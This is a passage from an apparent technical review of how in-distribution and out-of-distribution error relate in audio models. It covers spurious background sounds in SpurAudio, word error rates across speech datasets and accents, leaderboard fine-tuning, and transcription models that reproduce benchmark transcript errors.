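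ID and OOD error have a rank correlation of 0.70, so detectors with lower ID error tended to have lower OOD error. Differences in ID error that look negligible, such as 0.2% against 0.8%, accompanied differences of more than 20 points in OOD error. Among the five best detectors, though, the rank correlation is −0.6, and XLSR Mamba has both the highest ID error and the lowest OOD error.

Five detectors are too few to establish a falling trend, and their ID errors differ by only 0.3 points. The pattern resembles the one Baranger and Maison found with HuBERT features, since all five detectors build on large pretrained speech models and make almost no mistakes on the ID test. Dowerah and colleagues found that the error on ASVspoof 2019 was only weakly related to the average error over all 14 datasets. That test can separate poor detectors from good ones, but it is now so easy that it can't reliably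 rank the good ones.

### SpurAudio: background sounds tied to classes

Baranger and Maison used noise that was unrelated to the words. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) studied the opposite case, in which each kind of sound has its own backgrounds. They mixed foreground sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner or church bells, and made the background 8 dB quieter than the foreground. Two annotators chose four kinds of background for each kind of foreground and checked the mixtures for unintended sounds and backgrounds that were too loud or too faint. The final dataset has 16,378 mixtures.

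The task is few-shot classification. A model must classify recordings from classes that were not in its training data, given one or five labelled examples of each class. In the ID tasks, each class has the same backgrounds in the labelled examples and the test recordings. In the OOD tasks, the backgrounds change, and a test recording of one class may have a background that appeared with another class in the labelled examples. For example, if every labelled cough had a vacuum cleaner in the background, a model that relied on backgrounds would label a pig recorded with a vacuum cleaner as a cough.

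Nearly every method lost accuracy when the backgrounds changed, usually more with five labelled examples per class than with one. With a small convolutional network, for instance, a method called ADM lost 7 points with one example and 12 with five. To check that the background was responsible, Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested recordings with no background. Accuracy was higher than with switched backgrounds but lower than with the original ones, so the models had been using the background as a clue.

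ID and OOD accuracy still rose together. The table shows the results with five labelled examples per class. Its correlations are calculated from the average accuracies that Abu Ayoub and colleagues published for each method.

| Network that computes the features | Methods | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64, a small convolutional network | 26 | 48–82% | 47–73% | 0.96 |
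| ResNet12, a deeper one | 19 | 54–84% | 50–78% | 0.96 |
| CLAP | 11 | 95–97% | 81–96% | 0.80 |
| AudioMAE | 11 | 91–98% | 75–95% | 0.90 |
| AST | 11 | 94–98% | 77–95% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-Audio, with 7 billion parameters | 11 | 93–98% | 80–97% | 0.78 |

This agrees with Sanyal and colleagues' result on satellite images with correct labels, where a spurious feature lowered OOD accuracy without reversing the trend. With the small network, all 26 methods had higher OOD accuracy with five labelled examples per class than with one, even though the gap between ID and OOD accuracy usually grew.

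The last four rows are large pretrained models, for which the correlation is less useful than it looks. With Qwen2-Audio, it falls from 0.78 to 0.46 without Proto-LP, the best method on both tests. With CLAP, the method BPA has slightly higher ID accuracy than BD-CSPN (96.4% against 95.8%), but its OOD accuracy is 6 points lower. As with the deepfake detectors, ID accuracy does not predict OOD accuracy well when all the candidates are close to perfect.

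Abu Ayoub and colleagues traced much of the loss to how methods compare recordings. A network represents each recording as a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. A change of background mostly altered the vector's length, while the class depended more on its direction. Methods that measure the distance between vectors therefore treated a change of background as a change of class. Comparing directions alone helped with the small network, but less with ResNet12, where the background also affected the direction. Proto-LP, which also uses the similarities among the unlabelled test recordings, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points with the four large models. Other methods that use the test recordings together were less reliable, and two of them lost 7 to 8 points with Qwen2-Audio.

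The gap also grew as the researchers made the background louder. They describe this as strengthening the spurious correlation, but volume does not change how often a background accompanies a class. A louder background is easier to use as a clue, but it also covers more of the foreground, so this experiment mixes the effects of a spurious feature and ordinary input noise. In a cleaner test, they kept the volume the same and made every background from a class's labelled examples reappear in the test recordings of all the other classes. Every method then lost more accuracy than before.

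SpurAudio has a spurious feature but no label noise, and *FedAudio* has label noise but no OOD test. A speech experiment that could show accuracy-on-the-wrong-line would need both label noise and a spurious feature that changes at test time. One could give each spoken command its own background sound, corrupt the labels at several rates, train some models until they fit every label and stop others early, and then switch the backgrounds in the test. It would also help to confirm which sounds the models rely on. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) propose isolating the moments in a recording that explain a classifier's decision, having audio-language models describe them, and using a language model to find recurring descriptions, so that a person can spot when the classifier relies on an irrelevant background.

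## Speech transcription: what word error rates show across datasets

A command recogniser picks one word from a short list, so each answer is right or wrong. A transcription system writes down everything a person says, and many of its transcripts are partly right. Researchers therefore score it by word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

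Suppose someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and the system writes "turn a kitchen light off now". It has substituted one word and inserted another, which makes two errors for five spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 40%. Lower is better, and accuracy-on-the-line would appear as in-distribution and out-of-distribution WER rising together.

### Why WER fits the accuracy plots imperfectly

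Subtracting WER from 100% doesn't give the share of correct answers. A system that gets one word wrong in every ten-word sentence has a WER of 10%, but none of its transcripts is fully correct. WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions have no upper limit. If a speaker says "yes please" and the system writes "yes please yes please yes please", the WER is 200%. Subtracting that from 100% gives an "accuracy" of −100%, which has no probit value.

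Unfamiliar speech can cause such loops. *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances* (2020) describes models trained on LibriSpeech, which has 960 hours of audiobooks, and tested on 39,323 recordings of British conversation. Each recording had 5 to 15 words, but in 170 cases a model produced at least 200 characters, and sometimes more than 600.

A few loops can raise the overall WER considerably, because researchers usually add up the errors in all recordings before dividing by the total number of words. For example, 50 errors in 100 ten-word recordings give a WER of 5%, and one loop that adds 100 words raises it to 15%. In *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), the WER of NVIDIA's Canary model was 3.2% on clean Spanish and 205 percentage points higher on accented Spanish. One such result can determine the slope of a fitted line.

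### Transfer between datasets in 2020

*Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (automatic speech recognition), by Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), is an early systematic study of how transcription models transfer. They trained the same kind of network on each of five public English speech collections, then on all five together. They tested each model on all five collections and on social media videos that none of the models had trained on. The video column shows the average over three test sets of increasing difficulty, and all figures are WERs without a separate language model.

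| Training data | Hours | TED talks | Common Voice | Average of public tests | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, read aloud | 82 | 42.1% | 78.0% | 50.4% | 73.2% |
| TED talks | 452 | 7.9% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 33.4% |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading sentences | 693 | 47.0% | 15.4% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 960 | 13.0% | 29.9% | 17.4% | 38.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 12.4% | 50.7% | 20.6% | 35.8% |
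| All five | 4,500 | 5.7% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 23.8% |
| All five, with added noise and echo | 4,500 | 5.8% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 23.3% |

Likhomanenko and colleagues concluded that no single public test was enough to measure transfer, and that the average over several was a good proxy for real noisy speech. In their own regressions, however, WER on the TED talks alone predicted WER on the videos with an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for Common Voice. In the seven rows of the table, R² is 0.86 for the average and 0.96 for the TED talks, so the TED talks alone were also a good proxy.

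WER on Common Voice predicts WER on the videos poorly because of one model, which was trained on Common Voice and has a WER of 15.4% there but about 70% on the videos. Removing that model raises the R² between the two datasets from 0.26 to 0.86. A test set that otherwise predicts OOD performance well can thus fail to do so when only one of the models being compared was trained on data from the same source. With so few models, the exact R² values mean little, but the change is large enough to take seriously.

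The last two rows show the effect of noise in training. Likhomanenko and colleagues took the model trained on all five collections and trained it further, adding background sounds to some recordings and simulated room echo to others. Its average WER rose by 0.2 points on the public tests. It fell by half a point on the videos and from 56.9% to 51.7% on CHiME-6, a set of recordings from dinner parties. ID error rose slightly while OOD error fell, but a comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend. The transcripts were unchanged, so the experiment concerns input noise, as in the command-recognition study.

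### Separate lines for separate training data

Speech Robust Bench covers 114 conditions, including background noise, echo, accents, meetings and deliberate attacks. For each condition, Shah and colleagues measured how far a model's WER rose above its WER on clean speech, then adjusted the rise for the difficulty of the recordings. Models with lower WER on clean speech tended to degrade less. Among the nine English models in the main results, clean WER and average degradation have a linear correlation of 0.75.

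This is somewhat stronger than accuracy-on-the-line requires. If noise raised every model's WER by the same amount, clean and noisy WER would lie exactly on a rising line, but degradation would not vary with clean WER.

For deliberate attacks, Shah and colleagues reported a much weaker positive relation across all their models. Among the same nine models, the correlation is −0.36, but nine models are too few to distinguish that from zero. Miller and colleagues' theorem also gives no guarantee for this kind of shift, where an attack is computed against each model separately.

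The choice of models matters as much as the choice of test. Shah and colleagues' detailed results allow a comparison of LibriSpeech WER with degradation on accented English for three groups of models:

| Models | Number | LibriSpeech WER | Degradation on accented speech | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet | 5 | 1.6–2.0% | 3.8–5.8 | 0.97 |
| wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech | 6 | 1.8–3.7% | 12.9–25.4 | 0.94 |
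| OpenAI's multilingual Whisper | 5 | 3.9–8.2% | 3.7–13.9 | 0.98 |
| All three groups | 16 | 1.6–8.2% | 3.7–25.4 | 0.19 |

LibriSpeech WER predicts degradation on accented speech very well within each group of models, but hardly at all across groups. The best wav2vec model makes fewer than half as many errors on LibriSpeech as the largest Whisper model, yet it degrades 3.6 times as much on accented speech. Miller and colleagues saw the same pattern in animal photographs, where networks with different pretraining followed separate lines. The speech groups also differ in architecture, so training data may not fully explain the pattern. Whisper offers the cleanest comparison because its five models share their training data and differ mainly in size.

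Public rankings compare models from many developers, and the relation is weakest in such comparisons. Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of transcription models, but fifth on Speech Robust Bench. The largest Whisper model ranked tenth on the leaderboard but was the most robust of the nine models compared.

### Accents across successive systems

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined whether newer systems treat accents more evenly, testing 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. The systems included Google's Chirp 3, a commercial service, and many openly released models.

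The gap between a standard accent and the worst-served accent shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. The largest increase in WER from one model to the next was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading short English sentences. It occurred between a version of Whisper and the next model released, MMS, which Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages and not as a successor to Whisper.

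To compare setbacks, Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one was worse and averaged the rise in WER. On the set with the 65-point setback, the average was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 for speakers of mainstream US English. The minority accent had the larger average on all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant on six. Speakers of mainstream US English also had large setbacks on the Speech Accent Archive, averaging 11.6 points against 11.7 for Korean speakers, mostly because one version of Whisper did badly on their speech.

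These results show that the relation between the two error rates is unstable but not inverse. If it were inverse, the systems with the lowest WER on mainstream US English would have the highest WER on minority accents. In the largest setbacks, WER rose for both groups of speakers, but much more for one of them. Metzger and colleagues don't report a correlation across the 16 systems, so we can't tell from this evidence how closely the two error rates move together. WER on mainstream US English is also often close to zero, which leaves little variation to predict from.

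The instability is still a problem for anyone choosing a system. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered accents, so a buyer could easily miss a large drop in accuracy.

### Fine-tuning for a Turkish leaderboard

ID and OOD error did move in opposite directions when Gündüz (2026, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*) fine-tuned a Whisper model on 997 hours of Turkish recordings, assembled to resemble a community leaderboard's public tests. WER fell from 12.2% to 9.0% on one of these tests, made from media channels' videos, and the model took first place. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, WER rose from 11.9% to 12.8%.

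A test built by another team gave stronger evidence. It has 100 Turkish sentences, each in 20 versions with different amounts of noise and audio compression. The original model had a WER of 10.9%, and the fine-tuned model had 13.5%. Four related fine-tuned models were also worse than the original, by 1.3 to 4.4 points, and all five differences were statistically significant.

ID testing would not have revealed the damage. Gündüz had built a 120-clip test from the pool of recordings used for training. On it, one of the fine-tuned models had a WER of 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for the original. On the other team's test, the same fine-tuned model was 1.3 points worse than the original.

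Gündüz attributes the loss to the narrow range of the training recordings. More than half of them came from a podcast collection whose transcripts nobody had verified, so transcript errors may also have contributed. His experiments don't separate the two causes.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In a controlled comparison in Kazakh, Gündüz fine-tuned two kinds of model on the same recordings, three times each. OOD error rose by 2.2 points for a model that uses the text it has already written to predict the next piece, but fell by 3.5 points for a simpler design, called CTC, that predicts each piece separately. In Turkish, a later attempt used a larger model and more varied recordings. On the sentences from which the other team had drawn its test, WER barely changed, from 8.3% before fine-tuning to 8.2% after. That was one training run with several changes at once, so it doesn't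 show which change helped.

Independent tests need accurate transcripts, which are expensive. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (Waheed, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's WER without transcripts by comparing its output with that of a strong reference model and measuring how well the text matches the sound. Across more than 40 models and 14 datasets, the estimates were within ten points of the true WER on average. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse like Canary's on accented Spanish, but not the Turkish reversal.

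### Models that reproduce a benchmark's mistakes

Wrong transcripts in a test set can make a worse transcription look better. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied this in VoxPopuli, a widely used set of European Parliament recordings. They used several models to find places where the official transcript contradicts the audio, and human annotations confirmed 93% of the errors found. The errors affected about 3% of the words in the transcripts.

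Of the 11 openly released models tested, the six with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the reference transcripts. The models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Because the errors affect 3% of words, reproducing 18% to 30% of them lowers the measured WER by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, and reproducing 10% lowers it by 0.3. Some of the leading models' advantage therefore probably comes from reproducing these errors.

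*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a summary by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird published by the voice AI company Hume, gives the example of a recording in which the speaker audibly begins with "Thank you, Mr. President" but the official transcript omits "Thank you". Six of the 11 models also omitted it. When a synthetic copy of a more recent parliamentary speaker's voice read the same sentence, only one model omitted the words.

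Reproducing errors in a benchmark's transcripts could in principle lead to accuracy-on-the-wrong-line. For example, two models might each misrecognize 4% of words on any recording. One outputs the words it recognizes, while the other has also learned to reproduce all the systematic errors that affect 3% of words in the benchmark's transcripts.

| Model | WER on the benchmark | WER elsewhere, if the habit carries over | WER elsewhere, if it does not |
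|---|---|---|---|
| Writes what it hears | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Reproduces the benchmark's errors | 4% | 7% | 4% |

Lebryk and colleagues' results are closer to the last column. The models mostly stopped reproducing the errors when a generic voice read the text, or when the researchers added a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the recording. The benchmark scores overstate the models' accuracy, but there is no evidence that reproducing these errors makes the models worse on other speech. It is also unclear how the models learned to do this. They were no better at reproducing errors for speakers who also appear in the training data, so simple overlap between the training and benchmark data doesn't explain it.

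In May 2026, shortly before this study, the Open ASR Leaderboard added private recordings that developers can't tune to. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) says that the headline average still uses only the public tests unless users switch the private ones on.

### Wrong transcripts in training data

The closest counterpart to Sanyal and colleagues' label noise is a training transcript with wrong words. *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets* (Bataev, 2025) deleted, inserted or substituted 20% or 50% of the words in LibriSpeech, then trained models with methods that let them skip a doubtful word or stretch of audio. *Investigation of Training Label Error Impact on RNN-T* (2021) had already studied wrong transcripts for the same type of model.

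Bataev reviews earlier experiments with CTC models in which inserted words did more harm than substituted ones, and ordinary training failed altogether when the insertion rate was 50%. He also describes a training method designed to tolerate every kind of error, but it did not fully replace removing the errors. Models trained with this method had a WER of 12.5% on the harder LibriSpeech test when they used raw audiobook transcripts, and 8.2% when they used the carefully filtered version of the data.

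A small amount of accurate data can repair much of the damage. In *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025), researchers corrupted a growing share of the training transcripts, then fine-tuned each model on ten minutes of accurately transcribed speech. When they had corrupted fewer than half of the transcripts at random, fine-tuning seemed to cancel the effect. Even a model trained only on transcripts with every word misspelled reached a WER of 24.5% after fine-tuning. The accurate data might have worked without the corrupted transcripts, but the researchers concluded that training on those transcripts first made it much easier to learn from so little accurate data.

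Bataev measured WER only on LibriSpeech, the source of his training data. No study appears to have plotted ID against OOD error for transcription models trained with controlled amounts of transcript noise, so it remains untested whether wrong transcripts can reverse the usual positive correlation between the two.
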